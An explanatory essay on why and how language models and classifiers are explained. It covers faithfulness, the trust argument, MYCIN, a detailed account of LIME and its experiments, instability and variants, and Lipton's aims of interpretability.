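# Trust and Transparency as Reasons for Explaining Language Models

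## What it means to explain a language model, and why people ask for it

An explanation of a language model is information about why the model gave a particular output, in a form that a particular audience can understand. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, have developed many ways of producing such explanations. They commonly argue that people need explanations to trust a model and that models ought to be transparent. However, different researchers mean different things by "trust", "transparent" and even "explain".

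### One review, three explanations

A shop uses a classifier, a model that sorts texts into categories, on its product reviews. One customer wrote, "Great sound, but the battery died after a week and nobody at support replied." The classifier labels this review "negative" with a probability of 0.94, and the shop's manager wants to know why. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

One kind of answer gives each word a score for its influence on the output. Researchers call this feature attribution. The simplest way to get the scores is to delete a word, run the classifier again and see how far the probability moves. Without "died" it falls to 0.60, so "died" scores 0.34. Without "Great" it rises to 0.97, so "Great" scores −0.03. If f(x) is the probability for the whole text x, the score of word i is:

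a_i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several other ways to compute such scores. Some methods use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word. Others fit a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, as the LIME method of 2016 does, or average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words (Shapley values). Still others use the model's attention weights. The scores can depend on the method. If "died" and "nobody" are each enough to make a different classifier label a review negative, deleting either word alone changes almost nothing, so the deletion method scores both near zero even though together they determine the result. Sun notes that scores for single words cannot capture such interactions.

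The manager could instead get an extract, such as "the battery died after a week", or a written reason, for instance that the customer liked the sound but the product failed early and the company did not help. Researchers call both rationales. When a language model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, that text is its chain of thought. A chain of thought does not necessarily show how the model reached its answer, even though it comes first.

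Word scores computed after the classifier has made its prediction are a post-hoc explanation, which leaves the model as complicated as before. Transparency means understanding how the model itself works, though lawyers use the word for a duty to disclose information. Interpretability is the extent to which people can understand a model, but as Zachary Lipton pointed out in 2016, writers use the term for several different things. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) also distinguishes between extracting an insight from a model and communicating it. A column of Shapley values on a developer's screen does not yet explain anything to the shop manager, who needs somebody to select what matters, present it and tell her how to read it.

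She asks because the classifier is a black-box model, so she can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow what happens in between. Sometimes this is because a company keeps its model private, but often it is because the model is so large. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) observe in *Explaining Explanations* that anyone with access to a neural network can explain it completely by revealing every parameter and mathematical operation. But such a list would not help anyone understand the model. For ResNet, a well-known image classifier, it would include about 50 million parameters and, for a single picture, some 10 billion operations. Today's leading language models are far larger.

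Without looking inside the classifier, the manager can still know its held-out accuracy, which is the share of correct outputs on examples that the developers kept out of the training data. If the classifier gets 95 of 100 such reviews right, that is good evidence of how it will do on other reviews of the same kind. It is weaker evidence of how it will do on reviews of a new product line, or on reviews from customers who use slang that the test didn't include.

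An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose the classifier had learned that reviews mentioning "support" are nearly always complaints, and gave little weight to the battery. The extract about the battery would then be unfaithful, but readers would still find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a system with an extra component that learns from sample explanations to generate a text justifying the model's decision. This training encourages text that convinces people, but it doesn't guarantee that the text is true of the model.

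Trust is a person's belief that a model will do what they expect when something is at risk, while reliance is acting on the model's output. The two usually go together, but trust guides reliance without completely determining it, as Lee and See (2004) write in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people work with automated systems. For example, a manager who has to sort 40,000 reviews by Friday may use a classifier despite having little trust in it.

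### The argument from trust

Many institutions hold that trust in AI requires explanation. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, collected examples of this view before disputing it. NIST, the American standards laboratory, treats explainability as a precondition for judging an AI system trustworthy. An editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* called making algorithms open to interpretation "a necessary first step" for trust, and Google's guidance on good practice described interpretability as crucial to it. Among researchers, Gilpin and colleagues hold that humans need explainability to trust black-box methods, and Calderon and Reichart hold that end-users who understand how a system makes decisions are more likely to trust it.

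These statements are compatible, but they don't all make the same claim. NIST's is about finding out whether a system deserves trust, while Calderon and Reichart's is about whether people will trust it. An explanation could lead people to trust a system without showing whether it deserves trust, and the reverse is also possible.

Spelled out, the usual justification runs roughly like this:

1. Language models are opaque.
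2. People will not act on opaque outputs, or should not.
3. Explanations give people an understanding of the model.
4. People who understand the model trust it.

By this reasoning, models should come with explanations. Experiments can test part of the argument, but part of it depends on how one defines the terms.

Hardly anyone disputes that language models are opaque, but how opaque a model is depends on who is examining it. A developer with full access and a month to study a model can find out things about it that a customer never could.

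People often act on opaque outputs, so the claim that they *will not* is false as a general rule. Shen points to doctors who trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and to heart patients who check their pulse by hand after getting a pacemaker but gradually learn to trust the device. These comparisons are weakened somewhat by the fact that some engineer understands the pacemaker, whereas no engineer understands a large language model in that way. But Shen also mentions people who bet on chess experts because of their past results, and nobody understands a chess expert's thinking the way an engineer understands a pacemaker.

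The claim that people *should not* act on opaque outputs is normative, and experiments alone cannot settle it. The answer depends mainly on how far other evidence can justify trust. Shen argues that being able to run a model at will and watch its behaviour is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that insight into its inner logic is neither. This seems too strong as a general claim, because testing works best when people can state beforehand what the model must do and can collect enough examples of the conditions in which they will use it. The shop manager can probably do both. A hospital that wants a model to behave sensibly with patients unlike any it has seen may not be able to. Shen does grant that interpretability can help when people have underspecified what they want or have little data.

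Researchers can test whether explanations give people *understanding*, but only after deciding what counts as understanding. If it means a feeling of having grasped something, a questionnaire is enough, but if it means being able to predict what the model will do with the next review, researchers have to test people on new reviews. The feeling and the ability don't always occur together. Gilpin and colleagues describe a tension between accuracy and readability. A more complete explanation lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations, but the descriptions that are easiest to read often have little predictive power. Faithfulness also matters, because someone who closely studies an unfaithful explanation will end up with a clear but wrong picture of the model.

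The idea that understanding a system leads people to trust it is called the "explainability-trust hypothesis." *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust (XAI is short for "explainable AI"), takes the term from Lena Kästner and colleagues and notes that many studies assume the hypothesis, although experiments have given mixed results. If trust is an attitude that people report, the hypothesis can be tested empirically. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation. This gives the hypothesis some support, but only a modest amount for a claim that so many papers treat as self-evident.

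The correlation should not be perfect, because an explanation can show that something is wrong. If the manager learns that her classifier reacts to the word "support" and to little else, she ought to trust it less. The explanation was useful, but anyone who counts only rising trust as success would have to score it as a failure. So the last link also depends on a definition. *Contextual Trust* (2023) argues that if researchers do not know what trust is, claims that explainability or transparency guarantees it are hard to take seriously. Some now call trust "warranted" only when a model's actual trustworthiness has caused it.

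The argument also assumes, without saying so, that more trust would be a good thing. That may be true for a model that works, but a reassuring explanation of one that doesn't work does harm. Gilpin and colleagues call it fundamentally unethical to give people a simplified description in order to raise their trust when they cannot understand the description's limitations.

### Before 2016

People were building AI systems that could explain themselves long before language models. In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules gathered from human specialists) that advised doctors on diagnosing and treating infections. Its ability to explain itself began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the developers' 1984 book about the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the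 rule the program was working on in the programming language LISP. The group then realised that showing the same rule in English would give doctors a partial justification for the program's questions.

Later versions had two commands, WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues) reproduces a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The user types WHY, and the program replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism. It lists three facts it has already established (the organism's Gram stain, its rod shape and its use of oxygen) and prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, for a particular family of bacteria. The user can then type HOW to ask where any of the facts came from. For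 the Gram stain, the reply is "You said so", with the number of the question.

MYCIN could do this because it kept a tree-shaped record of every goal it had pursued and every rule it had tried, and because its rules used only about 60 basic building blocks, each with a template for turning it into English. The explanation was a translation of the rule that the program was actually using, so making it faithful took little extra work. But users wanted more than faithfulness. The developers found that MYCIN's answers were often inadequate because the program contained no information about why a rule held, that is, the biological mechanism that connected its "if" to its "then".

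*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Explanations can help with acceptance because, according to the chapter, users who see how a system reaches its conclusions on several test cases, and find the process reasonable, will be more likely to trust its conclusions on new ones. The chapter also gives a reason less concerned with persuasion. Doctors are morally and legally responsible for acting on advice, so they have to understand it.

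Doctors have also said that they want explanations from computer advisers. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, a study first published in 1981, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians to rate what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). Explaining its decisions ranked first of 15 items, with an average of 1.42. Never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked second from last, at −0.45. That ordering makes sense if the doctors expected to check the advice and overrule it when necessary. However, the sample leaned towards doctors interested in computing. Of the 146, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and only 61 of the 149 other doctors who received the questionnaire returned it.

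MYCIN's developers took the survey as confirming their early intuition that explanations would encourage doctors to accept such systems. However, the survey showed only that doctors said they wanted explanations. MYCIN never went into clinical use, so its developers could not test whether explanations would change what doctors did. Darlington (2008) complained that researchers on medical expert systems had largely ignored explanation since MYCIN, and that few such systems gave acceptable explanations.

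Better evidence on behaviour came from outside medicine. In 2000 Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl showed users of MovieLens, a film recommendation website, different explanations of a recommendation and asked how likely they would be to see the film. A plain chart of how people with similar tastes had rated it did especially well. The users' answers measure how persuasive an explanation is, which matters to a website that wants people to take its suggestions, but an explanation can be persuasive even when the film is bad.

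*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students used an automated aid to judge whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of terrain. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Students who had that explanation trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when the trust was unwarranted. A study that measured only trust would therefore have counted the explanation as a success even when it led people to rely on a poor aid.

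## LIME: explanations proposed as a way to decide whether to trust a classifier

The MovieLens and camouflage studies measured how readily people accepted a system's advice. Helping people judge whether they should accept it is a more demanding aim. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) pursued that aim with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME can explain any classifier because it only needs to run the classifier many times, without access to its internals.

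The paper starts from the familiar claim that people will not use a model or a prediction they do not trust. It cites the same two studies as evidence that explanations increase acceptance, but its own experiments use a better standard than acceptance. In one of them, an explanation succeeds if people stop trusting a bad model.

### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably after deployment. They illustrate the first with a doctor whose computer predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can use her medical knowledge to judge whether these are good reasons. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system has to judge the model as a whole, and it can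 learn little from one patient's symptoms.

Developers usually judge a whole model by its accuracy on held-out data, but the paper gives several reasons why this can mislead them. One is data leakage, where the training and held-out data contain a clue that will be missing when people use the model. A model that exploits the clue scores well on the held-out data. In one case the paper cites, patients' ID numbers correlated strongly with the outcome the model had to predict. Another reason is dataset shift, where the data the model is used on differ from its training data. Accuracy may also be the wrong goal. A company might prefer a slightly less accurate recommendation model that ignores clickbait, because clickbait drives users away in the long run.

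The paper's main example is a classifier that sorts messages from old internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It got 94% of held-out messages right. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Readers of that explanation can see the problem without knowing any machine learning, but they do need to know that "Posting" is irrelevant to atheism, and the proposal depends on people having that sort of knowledge.

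### How LIME explains one prediction

The shop's review has 14 different words: "Great sound, but the battery died after a week and nobody at support replied." LIME represents it as a list of 14 ones, where each 1 means that a word is present. The classifier may use something much harder to read, such as long lists of numbers that encode word meanings, but the explanation refers only to which words are present or absent.

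LIME then makes thousands of copies of the review, deleting words at random from each. For each copy, it picks how many words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then picks which ones. One copy might read "Great battery died week support". The classifier gives each copy a probability of "negative", which LIME records in a table alongside the words that were present.

Copies that resemble the original should count for more, since the aim is to describe how the classifier behaves near this review. LIME therefore gives each copy z a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original x:

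π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

This function is the proximity kernel, and σ is its width. A small σ concentrates the weight on copies missing only a few words. For text, D is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of numbers. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) shows that, in the published software, the weight depends only on the share of words missing. With the default width, a copy of the shop's review missing one word has a weight of 0.99, a copy missing seven has 0.50, and a copy missing 13 has 0.01.

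Finally, LIME fits a simple model g to the table. In the paper g is linear: it gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words that are present. The best g makes this weighted squared loss as small as possible:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for a copy, z′ is the copy's list of ones and zeros, and the sum runs over all the copies. A linear model with hundreds of words would be hard for a reader to understand, so LIME adds a penalty, Ω(g), for complexity. For text, the penalty is zero if g uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more. The explanation is the g that minimises L + Ω.

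Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so the paper uses an approximation called K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. When the penalty is very strong, all weights are zero. As it weakens, words enter the model one by one, starting with the word whose presence correlates most strongly with the classifier's output. K-Lasso stops when K words have entered, then refits their weights by least squares, without the penalty. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees, here 1,000) took less than three seconds on a laptop.

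Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of this design. First, some behaviour can't be described by which parts of the input are present or absent. For instance, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch of the picture is responsible. Second, if the classifier is far from linear even close to the original input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well g fits the sampled copies and showing the result to the user.

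### What a linear explanation does to "not good"

A text of two words shows how a linear explanation can go wrong. Suppose that a classifier reads "not good" and gives a probability of 0.1 that the text is positive. For "good" alone it gives 0.9, for "not" alone 0.4, and for an empty text 0.5. (These numbers are invented.) If all four versions have equal weight and the linear model includes an intercept, a constant that applies whichever words are present, the best fit is:

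g = 0.675 − 0.45 (if "not" is present) + 0.05 (if "good" is present)

| Words present | Classifier | Linear fit | Error of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 0.1 | 0.275 | +0.175 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.725 | −0.175 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.225 | −0.175 |
| neither | 0.5 | 0.675 | +0.175 |

The fit misses every value by 0.175. The effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present. Adding "good" to an empty text raises the probability by 0.4, but adding it to "not" lowers the probability by 0.3. The linear model gives "good" a single weight, +0.05, which is the average of the two effects, so a reader would wrongly conclude that "good" hardly matters. The weight also has the wrong sign for "not good", the text the reader wants explained, because deleting "good" from it raises the probability.

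A model with one more term, −0.7 when both words are present, would fit all four values exactly. The weights would then be −0.1 for "not" and +0.4 for "good", and the extra term, which a list of single words can't include, would show that each word's effect depends on whether the other is present.

The weights also depend on the kernel. If a narrow kernel made the empty text count for almost nothing, the linear model could fit the other three points exactly, and the weights would become −0.8 for "not" and −0.3 for "good". The weight for "good" would change from slightly positive to clearly negative, even though the classifier and the text were the same. Mardaoui and Garreau found such a change in a real document, where LIME gave the word "came" a negative weight with a narrow kernel and a positive one with a kernel about twice as wide. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

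Their results for simple classifiers are more encouraging. They proved that if a classifier only checks whether certain words are all present, LIME, given enough copies, assigns large weights to those words and small weights to the rest. LIME can therefore work even when a prediction depends on a combination of words. For a linear classifier, the explanation is roughly proportional to each word's true contribution. LIME has trouble with "not good" because "good" pushes the prediction in opposite directions in different contexts, and the two effects nearly cancel.

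A few months after introducing LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) conceded a related problem in *Nothing Else Matters*. Even when an explanation is locally faithful, they wrote, people cannot easily tell how far the local region extends or where within it the linear approximation is good. They gave an example from film reviews in *Anchors* (2018). LIME's explanation of a sentence containing "not bad" gave "not" a positive weight. A reader who applied this to a sentence containing "not good" would wrongly expect "not" to make the prediction more positive.

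LIME's inventors proposed replacing word weights with rules, which they called anchors. An anchor is a set of words that almost guarantees the prediction whatever the rest of the text contains. For example, if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model will predict "positive" at least 95% of the time. The method estimates this percentage by randomly replacing the other words with similar ones. If either word is missing, the reader knows the rule does not apply. Some anchors are very narrow. For a prediction close to the classifier's decision boundary, the rule may have to list nearly every feature of the example, and the inventors say a LIME explanation may then be more useful.

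### Choosing which predictions to show

An explanation of one prediction reveals little about the whole model, and nobody will read thousands of them. The 2016 paper therefore includes a second method, SP-LIME (SP is short for "submodular pick"). Users decide how many explanations they are willing to read, and the method is designed to choose a varied set of that size.

It starts by explaining every example in a collection and putting the results into a table W, with a row for each example and a column for each word. The entry W_ij is the size of word j's weight in the explanation of example i, ignoring its sign. Each word then gets an importance score, I_j, which is the square root of the sum of its column. The value of a set V of examples is its coverage:

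c(V) = sum of I_j over all words j that appear in at least one explanation in V

A word counts once, however many of the chosen explanations contain it. Suppose the shop manager has time for two explanations out of three. The explanation of review A gives "died" a weight of 0.3 and "refund" 0.2. The explanation of review B has the same words, with weights of 0.4 and 0.1. The explanation of review C gives "slow" 0.2 and "screen" 0.1. The importance scores are 0.84 for "died", 0.55 for "refund", 0.45 for "slow" and 0.32 for "screen". A alone covers a total importance of 1.38. B would add nothing to that and C would add 0.76, so SP-LIME shows her A and C.

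Finding the best set exactly is impractical for large collections. SP-LIME instead builds the set one example at a time, always adding the one that increases coverage most. Coverage is submodular, meaning an example never adds more to a large set than it would to a smaller set inside it. For functions like this, the step-by-step method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

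Under this formula, a word that matters in only a few predictions gets a low importance score, so SP-LIME may leave out a rare fault. W also ignores signs, so a review where "not" counts as positive and another where it counts as negative look redundant for that word, although a reader looking for faults needs to see the contrast between them.

### Tests with simulated users

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME without human subjects, on classifiers that labeled book and DVD reviews (2,000 of each) as positive or negative. To check whether the explanations were faithful, they needed to know which words a classifier used, so they trained decision trees and logistic regression models that used at most ten words for any review. LIME's explanations, also limited to ten words, recovered over 90% of those words. A simpler method that deletes one word at a time did much worse on decision trees,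 because deleting a single word often left the output unchanged. These results are good evidence that LIME finds the right words in small, readable models, but much weaker evidence that it does so in complicated models, which are the ones that need explaining and for which there is no known set of correct words to compare against.

Another test simulated trust in single predictions. The researchers picked 25% of the words at random and labeled them untrustworthy, as if a user knew that they were headers or leaked data. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if it changed when they deleted those words. The simulated user, who saw only the explanation, distrusted a prediction if the output of LIME's linear model changed when the untrustworthy words were removed from it. The researchers scored the user's decisions with F1, which falls if the user trusts too many predictions or too few. LIME scored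 higher than the other explanation methods on all the classifiers tested.

The experiment's design favoured LIME in two ways. It defined trustworthiness by how a prediction changes when words are removed, which is what LIME's linear model learns to predict. Two of the rival methods list words without weights, so their simulated users distrusted a prediction if even one unacceptable word appeared in the list. A prediction could also count as trustworthy and still be wrong, because a classifier can make mistakes while relying only on acceptable words.

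To test trust in a whole model, the researchers added ten artificial words to the data. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, so a classifier could learn to use it. In the final test data, it appeared equally often in both classes. They then trained pairs of random forests whose test accuracy differed by at least five percentage points but whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1, too little to show which forest was better. The simulated user read some explanations, marked any artificial words in them as untrustworthy, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those words. Over 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often with LIME and submodular pick than with any other combination of methods. The simulated user recognised every artificial word in the explanations she read,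 which real people may not do.

### Tests with people

The researchers ran three tests with people, two of them on the Christianity and atheism messages. They compared the original classifier with a version they trained after removing many of the misleading words by hand. They also collected 819 web pages on each subject to test how well the two classifiers worked outside the discussion groups.

| Classifier | Original test messages | New web pages |
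|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Since the two kinds of web page were equally common, guessing would score 50%. The original classifier had learned very little about religion, but anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked it.

Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the one they thought would do better in the real world. They saw six messages, with up to six words highlighted in each. The explanations came from either LIME or the simpler word-deletion method, and the messages were chosen either at random or by submodular pick. This made four settings, with 100 people in each. In all four settings, most people chose the better classifier. LIME did better than word deletion, and submodular pick did better than random selection.

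Because even the simpler method worked, much of the benefit seems to come from showing people influential words at all. It is hard to say how much, because no group saw the messages and predictions without explanations. The paper cites an earlier study whose participants looked at many of the classifier's mistakes and still failed to notice the problems in the same data, which suggests that raw examples would not have been enough. Participants were also asked to compare classifiers, and a person can correctly prefer the one that gets 69% right without realising that it gets nearly a third of web pages wrong.

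In the second test, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Each saw ten messages, each with ten words highlighted, and marked the words that the classifier should ignore. Ten people did this, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately for each of them. Five new people then worked on each of the ten results, and five more on each of the resulting 50, so the last round produced 250 classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know that those pages existed. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove. With submodular pick, they removed 200 words on average, and 174 of those were each chosen by at least half of the workers.

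This is the strongest of the human tests because it measures how well the classifier does on new pages, which does not depend on anyone's opinion. It also shows that explanations can help people repair a classifier, as well as decide whether to trust it.

In the third and best-known test, the researchers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted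 the snow.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the test had no control group. Every student saw the photographs and answered the same questions twice, so some might have noticed the snow on a second look without any explanation. Twelve had already noticed it the first time, perhaps helped by the two telling mistakes. At least one student mentioned snow in the end and still trusted the classifier, since three students trusted it and only two failed to mention snow.

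In all three tests the researchers knew of a serious fault beforehand, and in the husky test they had created it on purpose. The faults were also easy to recognise once visible, since most people know that snow is not part of a wolf. The tests usefully show that explanations can expose faults of this kind, but not that they set people's trust at the right level in general. Testing that would also require good classifiers with strange-looking explanations, which people might wrongly reject, and bad classifiers with sensible-looking explanations, which people might wrongly accept. Later experiments by other researchers have measured both kinds of error.

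*Anchors* reports the next study by LIME's inventors, in which 26 students predicted what models would do with new examples, answering only when they were very confident. After the students had seen one LIME explanation, between 57.5% and 98.1% of their confident predictions were right, depending on the task. On the task with the lowest accuracy, students who had seen no explanation did slightly better.

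### Different runs, different explanations

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same prediction can produce different explanations. The 2016 paper called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the proximity weights, but later work contradicts this.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on the same examples and counted how often it selected each feature. They first used artificial data for which they knew the right answer. A decision tree split the data into six regions, and in each region three of the eight features determined the label. They trained a random forest on these data and used LIME to find the three most important features at one point in each region. In several regions, LIME mostly returned the features that the tree used to divide the data and missed the ones that mattered locally. At one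 of these points, LIME found the right features when it sampled ten times closer to the example. The supposedly local explanation had described something closer to the whole model, and users could not have known this from LIME's output.

They also tested classifiers on the discussion-group messages. For "Christianity" against "Atheism", LIME selected different words in different runs, and many of the words were uninformative. For a classifier that separated messages about electronics from messages about cryptography, LIME selected the same three words, "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", in every run on one document, but mostly uninformative words on a second. This difference between documents may come from the classifier, although Zhang and colleagues treat it as a further source of uncertainty in LIME. A classifier can use good evidence for one document and bad evidence for another, and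 a faithful explainer ought to show that.

They also describe the three words for the first document as meaningful and say the words make the model seem very credible. That is debatable, because Netcom was an internet provider and "sternlight" looks like the surname of a frequent poster. If so, these are the same kind of accidental clue that the 2016 paper warned about, and a stable explanation made a questionable classifier look good to experts.

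Results also vary by dataset. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, 50 runs of LIME on each of two defendants gave nearly the same features every time, including race and age. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, got less consistent results with breast cancer data. They asked for the five most important features, using 1,000 random samples per run. Only three features appeared in all 100 runs, and their order varied between runs.

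The instability comes from how K-Lasso selects features. It adds them one at a time, always picking the one that correlates best with what the model has not yet explained. When two features are almost tied, the random sample determines which is added, and that choice affects all the later ones. More samples help, but people rarely know how many they need. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) found that for IMDb film reviews, small changes in the number of samples led to markedly different explanations when there were fewer than about 4,000 samples. The software's default is 5,000.

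LIME's proximity weights can make its explanations less stable. *GLIME* (2023) compared LIME with a version that gave all samples equal weight, and the unweighted version was more stable, especially when the kernel was narrow. A narrow kernel keeps the explanation local, as intended, but it also gives most samples very little weight, so the explanation depends on the few that remain.

### Repairs

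Most repairs either improve the random sampling or avoid it. Zhou and colleagues improve it by adding a statistical test each time K-Lasso chooses between the two leading features. If the lead could easily be due to chance, their method estimates how many samples would settle the question and starts again with that number:

n′ = n · (Z_α / Z_p)²

Z_α is the threshold for the chosen level of confidence, and Z_p measures how clear the current lead is. With 1,000 samples, a Z_α of 1.645 and a Z_p of 0.8, the method would need about 4,200 samples. If two features are equally important, no number of samples will separate them, so the method needs an upper limit on samples. An accurate explanation would then be that the features are tied.

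*GLIME* draws samples differently and gets stable explanations from 200 to 400 of them. Other methods remove the randomness by using real training examples instead of random ones, but *OptiLIME* (2020) points out that this can give a poor approximation where training examples are scarce. *ITL-LIME* (2025), which also borrows real examples from a related dataset, compared several versions by how much their selected features overlapped between runs. In one test on a neural network, standard LIME scored 0.79, S-LIME 0.97 and ITL-LIME a perfect 1.00.

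A perfect stability score doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because a program that always answered "battery" would also get one. Disagreement between repeated runs can still show that an explanation is unreliable.

LIME now has dozens of variants. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, surveyed them and sorted the problems they address into five groups: explanations that are not local enough, poor fit to the model, instability, slowness, and results that people find hard to read. They found no public code for about half of the variants. Partly as a result, many papers compare their new version only with the original LIME, so nobody knows which variant is best. The survey lists only two variants specific to text, although several general ones can handle it.

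One of those two replaces words with similar words where standard LIME would delete them. Deleting words can produce a copy such as "Great battery died week support", which a customer would not write, and a classifier's output on it may reveal little about how it handles normal sentences. More samples cannot solve this problem. *LIME-LLM* (2026) also proposes probing models with fluent alternative texts instead of broken ones.

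All of these repairs depend on the classifier's owner acting in good faith, but Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that people can deliberately mislead explainers of this kind. LIME is still popular, which *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) attributes to its speed and its ability to work with any model.

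## What "interpretability" means

LIME limits each explanation to a few weighted words, on the assumption that people can understand a short linear model. Many researchers went further and treated linear models in general as interpretable and neural networks as uninterpretable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers rarely defined interpretability, gave different reasons for wanting it, and disagreed about what makes a model interpretable. He concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas and that some claims about interpretability only sound scientific.

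### What test scores leave out

Lipton argued that the various reasons for wanting interpretability all arise when test performance fails to reflect what matters once the model is in use. Developers need only a classifier's predictions and the correct labels to score it, so if people still ask for an interpretation after seeing the score, they must care about something that the score does not measure.

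In one of his examples, a company wants a hiring algorithm that picks productive employees, but it also wants to hire ethically and legally. Nobody knows how to turn ethics into a number that a training procedure can maximise. The mismatch can also come from changing conditions, as when an online shop adds new products and its customers' tastes shift.

This explains why people want more than a test score, but an interpretation won't necessarily give them what they want, and sometimes a better score would be enough. Lipton suggests that developers could remove part of the mismatch with richer training objectives and metrics. If missing a report of a burning battery is far worse for the shop than mislabeling a lukewarm review, its developers can count the first error more heavily without having to explain the model.

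### Five aims

Lipton sorted the reasons for wanting interpretability into five aims: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

Lipton pointed out that "trust" has competing meanings. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. Trust could also be a feeling, since people may be more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding serves no other purpose. Or it could mean confidence that the model will perform well on the real objective where that differs from the training objective. Lipton's example is a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. People might trust its accuracy but not trust it to correct for racial bias in its training data, or for the effects of over-policing some neighbourhoods.

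The last meaning of trust Lipton discusses is being comfortable with giving a model control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. Suppose a shop tests two classifiers, and each gets 95 of 100 reviews right. One fails on sarcastic reviews that the shop's staff would also misread, and the other fails on plain complaints that any employee would recognise. On Lipton's account, the first is trustworthy in this sense because the shop loses nothing by letting it replace the staff. But this standard compares the model with people, so a model that shared people's prejudices could meet it.

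Causality is an aim of interpretability because scientists hope to learn about the world from models. A simple regression might show a strong association between the drug thalidomide and birth defects. But supervised learning only finds associations, and an unobserved factor could cause both variables. An interpretation can therefore provide at most a hypothesis for scientists to test.

Transferability means that a model keeps working when circumstances change. Lipton's main example comes from Caruana and colleagues (2015), who described a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma. Asthma patients in the training data did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would get less of the treatment that had kept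 them alive. Testing on held-out data from the same hospitals could not reveal the problem, because those asthma patients had received the same aggressive treatment. A doctor who saw that the model associated asthma with lower risk could spot the problem immediately.

A readable model can still fail to transfer. The credit-scoring company FICO chose logistic regression, a kind of linear model, partly because it was interpretable. Yet borrowers can raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, even though this makes them no more likely to repay a loan.

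Informativeness matters when a person makes the final decision. Lipton gives the analogy of a PhD student who asks her advisor where to submit a paper. If the advisor just names a conference, the student can't combine the advisor's knowledge with her own. A diagnostic model could also help a doctor by showing her similar past cases, even if it revealed nothing about how it works.

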